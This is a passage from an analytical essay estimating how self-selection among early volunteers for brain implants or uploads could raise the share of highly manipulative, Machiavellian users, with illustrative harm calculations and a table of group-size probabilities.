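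A shift of half a standard deviation in the average might have little effect by itself. Companies already employ many people who are somewhat more manipulative than average, and rules and colleagues limit the harm they do. Most of the danger may come from a few extreme individuals, unless like-minded early users weaken one another's restraint.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the harm a person is likely to do with an implant increases tenfold with each standard deviation of Machiavellianism. In a group chosen by lottery, the highest-scoring 2.3 per cent would account for about 62 per cent of the expected harm. In the self-selected group, with r = 0.20 and 1 per cent coming forward, the expected harm per user would be about three times as high as in the lottery group. Nobody knows how steeply harm actually rises with the trait. If it rose only in proportion to a person's score, the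 expected harm per user would depend only on the group's average score.

Small changes in the average also have a proportionally larger effect at the extremes. About 1 person in 740 in the population is at least three standard deviations above average. Among the keenest 1 per cent, it would be about 1 in 170, more than four times as many. A thousand such volunteers would include about six of these people, compared with one or two among a thousand randomly chosen adults.

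A group chosen without self-selection could still include dangerous people. The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one person two standard deviations above average, assuming its members are chosen independently.

| Size of group | Chosen by lottery | From the keenest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 21% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |

Self-selection makes the biggest difference to very small groups. This is a concern in the scenario that began the debate, in which one upload or a handful gets far ahead, because a single bad choice might then be irreversible. Even a hundred users chosen by lottery would very likely include somebody highly manipulative, so choosing candidates well would not be enough without limits on what any one user could do.

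One advantage of a larger group is that a dangerous user faces others with the same abilities. If ten people had equally powerful implants and one tried to dominate the rest, the other nine could resist. A single enhanced person would have no equals to stop them. This protection would be weaker if the others were easily manipulated, or if one user had a better device or had started much earlier.

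None of these figures singles out the people whom writers on AI risk fear most. Someone both manipulative and callous would be more worrying than someone who was only manipulative, and more worrying still if they were also patient and capable. The traits overlap, but most people who score very high on one do not score very high on all. Testing whether such people are unusually keen on implants would take a much larger survey than anyone has run. To find just 100 people at least three standard deviations above average on Machiavellianism alone, researchers would need to survey about 74,000 adults.
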